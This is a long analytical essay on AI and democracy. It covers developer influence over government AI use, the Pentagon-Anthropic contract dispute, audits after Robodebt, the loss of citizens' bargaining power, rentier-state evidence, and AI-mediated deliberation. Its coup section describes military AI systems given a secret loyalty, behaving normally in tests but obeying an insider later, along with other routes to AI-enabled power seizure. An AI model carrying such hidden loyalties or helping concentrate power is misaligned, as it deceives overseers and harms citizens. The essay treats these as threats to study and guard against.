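A developer can influence how a government uses its model by setting usage rules, contract terms that forbid certain uses. It can also train the model on principles that affect which requests it refuses and how it frames its answers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that both can move value judgments from elected officials to developers, a shift they call normative centralisation. An official can read a usage rule and object to it, but may never notice a bias in the model's answers.

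Suppose a city uses a model to rank applicants for social housing by need. Someone has to decide whether a family with two children should come before an elderly man who has waited six years. If the council leaves this open, the ranking will depend on whatever the model learned in training. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that officials create and change policy while carrying it out, so automating their work also automates some of those choices.

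*Machine Advisors* (Špecián 2024) describes how a developer's values can override a user's. Companies train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but these aims conflict. When a model withholds information because it might be harmful, the company's view of the right balance takes precedence over the user's.

Governments can write their own instructions for a model or train it further. They can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and one capable country could adapt such a model for its neighbours. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but point out that the necessary chips come from a few suppliers and that buyers tend to keep the default settings. Someone would also have to choose the adapted model's values. The worry therefore applies most to small countries and local councils without the staff to change what they buy.

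### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 but disagreed over how the department could use Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in their work for the department.

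The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In March 2026 a San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one of them. DW reported that she thought the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it. In August the San Francisco court found the same designation unlawful, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

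On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

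These rulings concern the government's power to penalise a supplier and leave open who should set the limits. After an earlier ruling in the government's favour, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives. People who like Anthropic's limits might object to those of a developer with different politics, which might forbid environmental inspectors from using its model against polluters.

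One reason for the company's limits is that "lawful" includes anything legislators have not yet banned, and they may not have foreseen what AI makes easy. Until they act, a supplier can slow an abuse by refusing to take part, much as a soldier or an official can. The government can also buy from someone else. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's side made this argument in court.

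The limits an AI company sets on how its model is used do little to stop a government that can easily switch suppliers. They work best when the model is hard to replace, which is also when the company's unelected power is greatest. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind every agency regardless of which model it bought.

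The dispute is weak evidence that developers quietly take over public value judgments, because the Pentagon knew about the limits, objected to them and had the power to retaliate. Researchers could look for less visible influence by giving similar officials models from different developers and comparing their decisions on identical cases.

### Whether better decisions are enough

Sorota would object to AI rule even if the models were accurate and gave honest reasons, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He draws on Francis Fukuyama's argument that people value democracy partly because it recognises them as free and equal. Someone applying for benefits can confront an official, who can listen and apologise, but a model cannot respect or disrespect anyone. On this view, a benefits system that used AI to decide claims could make fewer mistakes than before and still be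 less democratic.

This objection is too broad if it applies to every automated step. Few people would call a tax bill illegitimate because software added up the figures, since an elected legislature set the rates. The objection is stronger when the law leaves room for judgment, as in the housing example. Sorota also fears that people who let machines make everyday decisions will struggle to take back control of bigger ones, but he supports this with historical analogies rather than evidence about AI.

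Špecián bases his reply on how legislatures already take advice. He imagines representatives who consult language models instead of human experts but still debate and vote themselves. Human experts also make mistakes, and some have funders or careers to protect. An assembly can cope with bad advice because members have to defend their claims in debate, and any remaining random errors tend to cancel out in the vote. He also suggests consulting several models and having them write dissenting opinions.

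As in the jury example, a vote would not cancel mistakes that all the members picked up from the same model. Špecián also limits his argument to assemblies. A benefits office has no debate or vote that could catch an error, only an official with two minutes per case, so it needs other safeguards.

### Records, appeals, suppliers and responsibility

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies keep a record of each AI-assisted decision, including the information used, the model version and its instructions. In the housing case, a reviewer could then remove the $900 payment and rerun the claim several times. If the refusal consistently became an approval, the reviewer would know that the payment had affected the decision, whatever explanation the model had generated.

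Such records are of limited use if only the agency can see them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and creating or expanding a body to audit the systems. If 3 percent of the office's 100,000 decisions were wrong, a random audit of 1,000 would find about 30 mistakes, even if nobody had appealed. That would be enough to estimate the true error rate at between roughly 2 and 4 percent.

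Appeals alone would miss most of the errors. If they were all wrongful refusals and one in twenty of the people affected appealed successfully, 150 people would get their benefits, leaving 2,850 without them. The commission also recommended publishing tribunal decisions with significant legal or policy implications and bringing them to senior officials' attention. An agency that loses an appeal should have to search its records for other people with the same problem. This would have helped far more Robodebt recipients than correcting one file at a time.

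More than three years after the commission's report, Australia still had no legal framework for automated decisions. The government had given its Attorney-General the job of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to implement the commission's recommendations on automated decisions, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported.

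Using several suppliers gives a government more bargaining power and lets it compare their models' answers. Suppose two models each get 3 percent of 100,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and officials re-examine every disagreement. If the models' mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only about 90 cases, but if they share half their mistakes, both will be wrong in 1,500. Three leading models distorted people's political writing in similar ways, which suggests that agencies should test for shared errors before relying on this check.

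Naming a responsible person helps only if that person can change the system. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises on drafting Australian laws, bases the choice of whom to name on who holds decision-making power and responsibility under the legislation. That is fairer than blaming an official who had two minutes to check a model someone else chose. The responsible person should be able to suspend the system, and should have to do so if an audit finds too many errors. They should also remain answerable after leaving the job. The Robodebt commission recommended changing the law so that Australia's Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads.

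## Loss of citizens' bargaining power

Robodebt's victims could vote, sue and talk to reporters, and the government eventually paid them back. Governments give in to such pressure partly on principle and partly because they need their citizens. According to the arguments about power, AI makes governments need their citizens less, which gives them less reason to give in.

The reasoning has four steps:

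1. Rulers respond to citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes, military service and everyday compliance.
2. AI could supply these things, or make it cheap to compel them.
3. Rulers who depend less on citizens lose less by ignoring them.
4. Governments would therefore respond to citizens less, even where elections continue.

The first step has good historical support, the second is a forecast, and the third follows almost by definition. The fourth is the weakest, because most of the evidence for it comes from countries that were not democracies to begin with.

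### How dependence gives citizens a say

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states follow their people's wishes partly because people vote and, less visibly, because the state cannot run without them. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

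Doing work that others need has never been enough by itself to give people bargaining power. Enslaved people did essential work but had no vote, because their owners could use force against them. Most pensioners no longer work, but politicians still seek their votes. Bargaining power therefore depends on force and votes as well as labour.

### When a ruler concedes

Suppose citizens demand something that would cost the ruler *C*. If the ruler refuses, there is a probability *q* that they stop cooperating. The ruler can then put up with the loss, *L*, or pay *S* to suppress the protest. Refusing also has an expected cost *V* at the next election or in court. A ruler who cares only about these costs concedes when

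*C* < *V* + *q* × min(*L*, *S*),

where min(*L*, *S*) is the smaller of the two.

In a hypothetical case, a government collects $1 billion a day and faces a demand for higher pensions that would cost $4 billion. Unions threaten a 20-day strike, with an even chance of carrying it out. Revenue falls in proportion to output. This example sets *V* to zero to isolate the effect of the strike.

| Situation | Output halted | Loss from strike | Cost of suppression | Expected cost of refusing | Result |
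|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work and policing | 60% | $12 billion | $15 billion | $6 billion | Concedes |
| AI does most of the work | 5% | $1 billion | $15 billion | $0.5 billion | Refuses |
| AI does most of the policing | 60% | $12 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | Refuses |

When AI does most of the work, the strikers would have to stay out for 240 days to cause the loss that a 20-day strike used to cause. The strikers lose when AI does most of the policing, even though the economy still needs them. Workers could therefore lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs.

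Citizens would lose bargaining power gradually. A strike that halts 5 percent of output would still win a demand that costs less than $0.5 billion, but the pension demand would fail once a strike could halt less than 40 percent. Citizens would therefore become unable to win their most expensive demands well before AI could do everything.

The figures are invented, and the condition does not account for rulers who care about their citizens or think they have no right to refuse them. Many rulers do, but citizens have usually wanted more protection than a ruler's good character provides.

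### What AI would have to replace

The economy still depends on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60 percent of US national income for over a century, despite mechanisation and computers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI might learn those other tasks too. This stability is some evidence against a sudden collapse in the labour share, but the machines of that period could do a narrower range of tasks than current AI.

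Forecasts of when AI could do all human work vary widely. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the 50 percent date for automating all human occupations was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. Both forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026.

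Government revenue is easier to measure, and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) proposes tracking where it comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If taxes on AI companies reached similar shares, governments would depend much less on taxing wages. But a rise in AI's share would not prove that citizens had lost influence, since voters might have asked for heavy taxes on AI companies.

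AI could also make rulers less dependent on police and soldiers. A secret police force once needed informers and clerks to watch a population, and their number limited how many people it could follow. AI can search camera footage and messages automatically. In 2019, the Carnegie Endowment think tank's AI Global Surveillance Index found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Autonomous weapons are less able to replace people. The US Defense Department's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems, but people still have to supply, repair and command them. They can refuse to cooperate too, although a ruler has far fewer of them to win over than an army.

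### Replacement that nobody intends

Researchers describe several routes to power concentration, in which a small group gains control over public decisions that others can no longer check. Some of these routes don't require anyone to intend that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a company might replace its staff with AI because its rivals have done so. Employing people involves payroll taxes and safety rules, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes human workers scarcer and AI more attractive. Governments automate their armies and offices for fear of falling behind other countries.

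Each of these decisions can be sensible for whoever makes it. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits lobbying against limits on it, which makes further automation easier. Politicians stay in office but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

Drago and Laine focus on public investment. They point out that parents may always prefer a human teacher, but this preference does not give anyone a reason to fund the school. Governments have paid for education partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. That reason disappears if people's earnings no longer matter to the budget.

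The two accounts disagree about who ends up in charge. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the people who own or tax AI systems become more powerful, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people may eventually hand most decisions to machines, because anyone who insists on human oversight falls behind.

Both scenarios require AI to keep improving until it can replace most people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. If progress stalled halfway, many workers might lose income while others kept the power to strike.

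A slow transition would also give citizens time to react. Early on, they would still have most of their bargaining power and could use it to get protections written into law. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would be gaining political influence at the same time, and that the change might look harmless because the economy was growing. These are reasons citizens might act too late, but they do not show that citizens would, and voters have often supported limits on companies that were making the country richer.

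### Deliberate seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and Hadshar's profile both cover the danger of people using AI to take power. A coup normally needs soldiers who will take part and others who will not intervene, which helps explain why mature democracies almost never have one. An official or company leader who controlled enough military AI systems could do without most of those people.

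80,000 Hours describes three ways to get such control:

- Developers could train military systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law.
- A company insider could give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally in tests and followed the insider's orders later.
- A country or company with much better hacking tools could take over or disable many systems at once.

A coup of this kind could happen without mass unemployment. Citizens might still do most of the work, as in the last row of the strike table, but be unable to use it as leverage. A coup could also happen quickly, so waiting for the labour share to fall would be a poor way to detect the danger.

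Seizing a government falls far short of controlling everything that matters, as the profile acknowledges. Armies also have strong reasons to test their weapons for hidden behaviour, and plotters might fear that an unreliable AI system would turn on them. The main worry is that competition between countries could lead armies to rush the testing. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so a government could remain vulnerable even after making most of its forces safe.

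### Economic dominance

Without breaking any law, a company could also become too rich for governments to control. Hadshar calls the extreme version "outgrowing the world". If AI can do AI research, the first developer to automate it might improve its systems much faster than its rivals and use the lead to enter one industry after another.

How much bargaining power citizens lose depends on how long a company keeps its lead in AI. Suppose a company starts with 1 percent of world output and grows by 50 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.5/1.03 each year, so the company passes half of world output in about 12 years and 99 percent in about 24. If everyone else can buy or copy the technology and grow by 40 percent a year, the company takes about 67 years to reach half.

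To dominate completely, an AI company would have to grow enormously without letting others catch up, yet the simplest way to earn money from AI is to sell it to others. If the company kept its best systems for itself, it would have to build factories, win customers and obtain land in countries that might refuse. Complete dominance therefore seems much less likely than a few companies becoming so important to tax revenue and defence that governments hesitate to regulate them.

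In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about her work, Hadshar discusses Wei Dai's argument that AI will make very large organisations more efficient because copies of one system coordinate better than people do. Hadshar doubts this because many specialised systems might do better than one, and an organisation that runs on copies of the same system could fail everywhere at once. She also thinks the effect would favour one actor only if that actor already had much better AI than the others.

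These routes can reinforce each other. In a fictional scenario from the profile, AI companies provide most US federal tax revenue by 2032 and hold seats on a secret council that directs AI development. When the president proposes blocking a merger between two of them, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. Nobody has staged a coup, but the government depends on the companies for revenue and advice. Hadshar says in the post that researchers have not settled which route matters most, and that many people work on measures that would help with only one.

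### What happened in countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the rents, or unusually high profits, that they collect from a resource such as oil. Few citizens work in oil production, and foreign buyers pay for most of the output. These countries offer the closest historical evidence of what happens when rulers need their citizens less.

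In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was. After allowing for income, religion, past government and OECD membership, he estimated that heavy reliance on oil exports lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Farming employs many people and brings the state less money directly, so the difference fits the idea that a state's dependence on its citizens affects how democratic it is.

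The effect was smaller in richer countries. In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, an oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per person were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Ross found no discernible effect in rich democracies such as Norway, Britain and the United States.

Countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, which makes the comparison hard to trust. When Ross allowed for anything peculiar to the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect shrank by about 60 percent. He reports in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with its own past. This is a serious weakness, although the method provides little information about countries that were rich in oil and authoritarian throughout the period.

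Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this objection. They collected data going back to 1800, followed countries through time, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to block democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) split the same data at about 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers. The difference persisted with fixed effects and did not depend on which year between 1982 and 1990 was used as the break.

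Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts. Oil then began to pay for the state. This fits the bargaining argument well, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe in the same years for reasons that had little to do with oil.

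Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the later research and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. The results for democracies conflict. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and a smaller number find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms weak ones. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule but no consensus that a general curse exists.

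An experiment that Ross describes suggests that citizens' behavior changes too. Among 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more, while a "windfall" treatment did not. People who no longer pay for their government may monitor it less closely, even if they have the power to object.

### Norway, Oman and the limits of the comparison

Norway is a counterexample. It had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and it put the profits into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had oil booms with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over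 Barrels* finds that politics in Guyana, where a huge oil boom is under way, has not changed in the way the theory predicts.

Norway shows that an established democracy with good institutions can survive when oil and gas income makes the state less dependent on its citizens. But the Norwegian state still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its army and offices. No country has tested whether good institutions would survive if the state hardly depended on its citizens at all.

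Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much citizens' welfare can vary between autocracies. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog that explains Oman's welfare spending by a credible threat of revolt. In the formula's terms, suppression looked expensive, so the ruler gave Omanis hospitals, though not the power to remove him.

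AI might weaken citizens more than oil did. An oil state still needs people to guard its wells and run its ministries, and it must prepare for the oil to run out. AI could do some of the guarding and administration, and would not run out. Cheap surveillance could also remove the threat of revolt that helped Omanis.

AI also differs from oil in who owns it. Andersen and Ross argue that oil became harmful to democracy when governments captured the profits. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government that stopped relying on taxpayers might come to rely on those companies instead. Citizens could lose influence either way, but a government that relied on companies would also lose some of its own power, and might look to voters for support against them. The oil evidence supports a general warning about governments that do not need their citizens, but oil is too different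 from AI to predict how much an established democracy would change.

### If AI spreads widely, or elites resist

Perhaps nobody will control AI tightly enough to dominate everyone else. Several companies could keep producing systems of similar quality, and cheap access could help ordinary people organise, find legal arguments and monitor officials. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that AI tools might let the majority coordinate much faster than today.

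Wide access to AI would make coups and economic dominance less likely. It would do less to prevent the gradual replacement of people by AI, because access to a tool doesn't give people something that others need. If everyone can use an AI accountant, the government loses nothing when one person refuses to use theirs. Broad ownership would help more, since people who own shares in data centres or receive income from a public fund can at least spend money and pay taxes.

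Most powerful people also have a lot to lose if one group takes over. Presidents, generals, judges and rival companies would have reason to resist, and they are better placed to do so than ordinary voters. 80,000 Hours accepts this as a serious objection but replies that these people might not notice the threat in time. Some might also try to seize power first because they expect someone else to do it.

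This resistance seems likely to prevent many of the most extreme outcomes, in which a handful of people control everything. It protects democracy less, because ten companies and three governments could keep each other in check for decades while paying little attention to voters.

### Whether votes would be enough

The best objection to the whole argument is that citizens in a democracy can vote, so they do not need to threaten a strike. In the pension example, suppose that refusing the demand raises the ruling party's chance of losing office by 10 percentage points. If the party would give up $50 billion to stay in office, *V* is $5 billion. That is more than the $4 billion cost, so the government concedes even if a strike would halt nothing.

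The fourth step therefore requires *V* to fall as well. Qureshi asked Hadshar why a country would take back voting rights that people had spent decades winning. Hadshar does not expect the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems supplied by large companies. The candidates compete over who will give unemployed voters the most money, while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and how AI develops.

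Voters in this scenario still have considerable power because politicians have to pay them to win elections, but they lose influence over decisions that don't directly affect their income. Hadshar's explanation for that loss depends on biased AI advice and captured parties, so it requires public opinion to be manipulated as well as citizens to lose bargaining power. Unemployed people with time to spare might instead take more interest in politics.

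A better reason to expect *V* to fall is that elections need enforcing. A president who loses can stay in office only if police officers, officials and soldiers cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. If AI systems do those jobs and obey whoever currently controls them, the president can ignore the result more easily. Courts have the same problem, because judges depend on other people to carry out their orders. On this reasoning, automated force threatens elections more directly than automated work does, and control of the police and army matters more than the unemployment rate.

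Researchers could study part of the question now by comparing how governments treat groups with similar voting power but different economic leverage. If politicians respond to pensioners and long-term unemployed people as much as to groups of workers with the same size and turnout, votes alone probably give people a lot of influence. If workers who can shut down ports or power stations consistently get more, economic leverage matters even where elections work well. This comparison could not show what happens when most citizens lose their leverage at once, because today's pensioners live in a state that still needs their children to work.

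## Using AI to improve public deliberation

Votes show a government how many people support something, but not why they support it or what compromise they would accept. Citizens' assemblies can provide some of this information. An assembly is a group of residents, usually picked by lot, who hear evidence on an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues, because organisers have to pay for trained facilitators, venues and participants' time.

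The political scientist James Fishkin thinks democracies struggle to achieve equality, mass participation and careful deliberation at once. Elections provide the first two, while assemblies give up mass participation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask whether language models could ease this trade-off by doing some of the work of human facilitators. In experiments, people endorse the texts that such systems write and end up slightly less divided. There is little evidence that any government has acted differently as a result.

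### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

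1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, which averaged 65 words in the experiments.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, from all the opinions.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best few drafts.
5. Participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
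6. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements in light of the criticisms, and participants vote again.

The voting rule compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five people are discussing a bus lane. Statement A supports a permanent lane, B supports a six-month trial, and C rejects the lane. The model predicts that two people will rank them A, B, C, that two will rank them C, B, A, and that one will rank them B, A, C. B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, even though only one person ranks it first. The rule also prevents near-copies of one statement from splitting its vote.

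When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that this simulated election did the most to produce statements that people endorsed.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the AI with people by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators got training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The AI wrote longer statements, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The AI's lead was modest, and none of the human mediators were professionals.

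The researchers measured division by the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. The gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average, so groups became less divided. In a group of five, one person joining the majority turns a 3–2 split into 4–1 and widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is like one person joining the majority in one of every five groups.

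Agreement did not increase among 372 other people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But these people did not talk to each other, so the comparison cannot show that the AI works better than a well-run conversation. Groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the benefit comes from having a mediator, human or AI, collect private opinions and propose a statement.

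The AI's statements gave weight to minority views as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and the AI gave their views a weight of 29 percent in its first statements and 36 percent in its revised ones. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence, and no government decision depended on it.

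Later work supports using AI differently, to prepare people to talk to each other. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 small groups. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than discussions in groups that did no reflection. The index covers how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. If scores follow a normal curve, an average discussion after using the chatbot would score higher than about 62 percent of those without reflection. Reflecting without AI was less effective, and the chatbot helped most in groups that disagreed.

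*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. If half the public were sceptical and sceptics were half as likely to join as everyone else, they would make up only a third of the participants. An agreement among the participants could then appear to have broader public support than it does.

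### Maps of opinion and predicted votes

Some systems map where people agree and disagree instead of trying to write a common statement. On Polis, an open-source platform, people post short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. Taiwan's vTaiwan programme uses Polis to inform government policy.

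Suppose 800 drivers and 200 cyclists vote on a street plan. If 95 percent of drivers and 10 percent of cyclists support wider car lanes, overall support is 78 percent. If 75 percent of each group supports a lower speed limit, overall support is 75 percent. An ordinary poll would rank the wider car lanes first, but a map of opinion by group would show that only the lower speed limit has majority support in both groups.

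A map of participants' votes keeps disagreement visible, and anyone with the voting data can check the totals. But people can vote only on statements that somebody has written, and their votes do not record their reasons. Fake participants could also make the map show a group that does not exist.

A method called generative social choice produces several statements, so it falls between a map and a single text. Its fairness condition is that any large enough and sufficiently like-minded group deserves a statement (Lazar and Manuali, 2024, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*). With 100 people and five statements, a like-minded group of 20 would qualify. In a test, 84 percent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally.

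Other researchers want AI to stand in for people who do not take part at all. Lazar and Manuali describe a project that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could vote on their behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that deliberate for people. It argues that a mediator saves organisers work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

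The Habermas Machine also predicts preferences, but only to choose which drafts people see, and people can then vote against those drafts. When a model casts the vote, nobody corrects its mistakes. Even a very accurate model can also produce the wrong result. Suppose 55 percent of citizens support a measure. A model that predicts 80 percent of supporters and 80 percent of opponents correctly would report 53 percent support, so the measure would still pass. A model that predicts 80 percent of supporters and 90 percent of opponents correctly is more accurate overall, but it would report 48.5 percent support, so the measure would fail. A small bias in one direction can therefore change the outcome even when a larger number of balanced errors would not.

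### AI in real consultations

Governments have mostly used AI to sort what people write. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. California has gone furthest, with its Engaged California programme. Staff use a language model to ask questions about the comments and sort them for the final report, Government Technology reported.

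| Project | People | How they joined | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| British online assembly | 200 | Representative sample | None, as it was an experiment |
| Fort Collins land use | Over 4,000 responses | Residents chose to respond | Unclear |
| California, Los Angeles fires | Over 900 | People affected by the fires chose to join | Organisers say it is shaping the recovery |
| California, government efficiency | Over 1,450 | State employees chose to join | Unclear |
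| California, AI policy | Not in the October announcement | Open sign-up, then smaller groups | None named in October |

After the Los Angeles fires of 2025, participants made more than 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options. An op-ed in the Miami Herald, co-written by the programme's director, says the resulting plan is "visibly shaping decisions" on burying power lines, fire-resistant building and faster permits. But officials might have taken these steps after a major fire even without the consultation. The state could make such claims easier to check by publishing its plans before a consultation and explaining afterwards what it changed.

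The statewide round on AI opened in May 2026. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) promised smaller discussion groups that would reflect the state's workforce. But the organisers drew those groups from people who had already signed up (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). The groups could match the workforce by age or occupation and still leave out workers who dislike AI too much to join an AI-assisted discussion about it.

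In October the state announced that participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for the safe use of AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will help guide policy, but names no decision that they changed. It is too early to expect such changes, since governments usually need more than a few weeks to act on a report.

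### Agreement and mutual justification

Lazar and Manuali doubt that agreement on a text is worth much by itself. People may endorse a statement because it is too vague to reveal their disagreement. In the bus-lane example, "the council should consider everyone's needs" might win more support than any of the three real proposals without settling anything. The participants in these experiments also had little at stake. A shopkeeper who expected the bus lane to ruin her business would probably read the wording more suspiciously.

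Enríquez and colleagues, who support AI-assisted deliberation, hold that legitimate decisions require "mutual justification", meaning that citizens give each other reasons as equals. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote only to the system, so they could learn each other's reasons from the group statement but did not have to answer them. Habermas's own work may not support the machine's goal either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critique by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

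Lazar and Manuali also want language models kept out of formal decision-making. People who lose a majority vote can follow the count and see that their votes had the same weight as everyone else's, which gives them a reason to accept the result. If a model writes the winning text, they cannot inspect how it did so, and running it again might produce a different one. Taking part also has value in itself because it lets citizens practise civic virtue, which some philosophers consider part of a good life. If models voted for them, citizens would lose this even if every prediction were right. They would also lose the chance to change their minds by meeting people who disagree.

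Lazar and Manuali see more promise in informal uses, such as helping people find information or moderating online discussions. They also point out that citizens' unwillingness to spend hours on deliberation is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of facilitators.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. Enríquez and colleagues accept that models should be kept separate from formal decisions, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether drafting a text counts as deciding. The objection is much weaker if assembly members can debate, amend and reject the draft than if officials present an AI-written consensus as the will of the public. Revel's approach largely avoids the problem, because participants still have to justify their views to each other after talking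 to the chatbot.

### Who controls the summary

A fair voting rule does not help much if someone controls which statements reach the vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine highlight disagreement instead of consensus. An organiser could also use the prompt to exclude certain compromises. If the bus-lane prompt ruled out temporary measures, statement B would not reach the vote, and A would beat C by three votes to two. The council would get a mandate for a permanent lane, although three of the five people preferred a trial.

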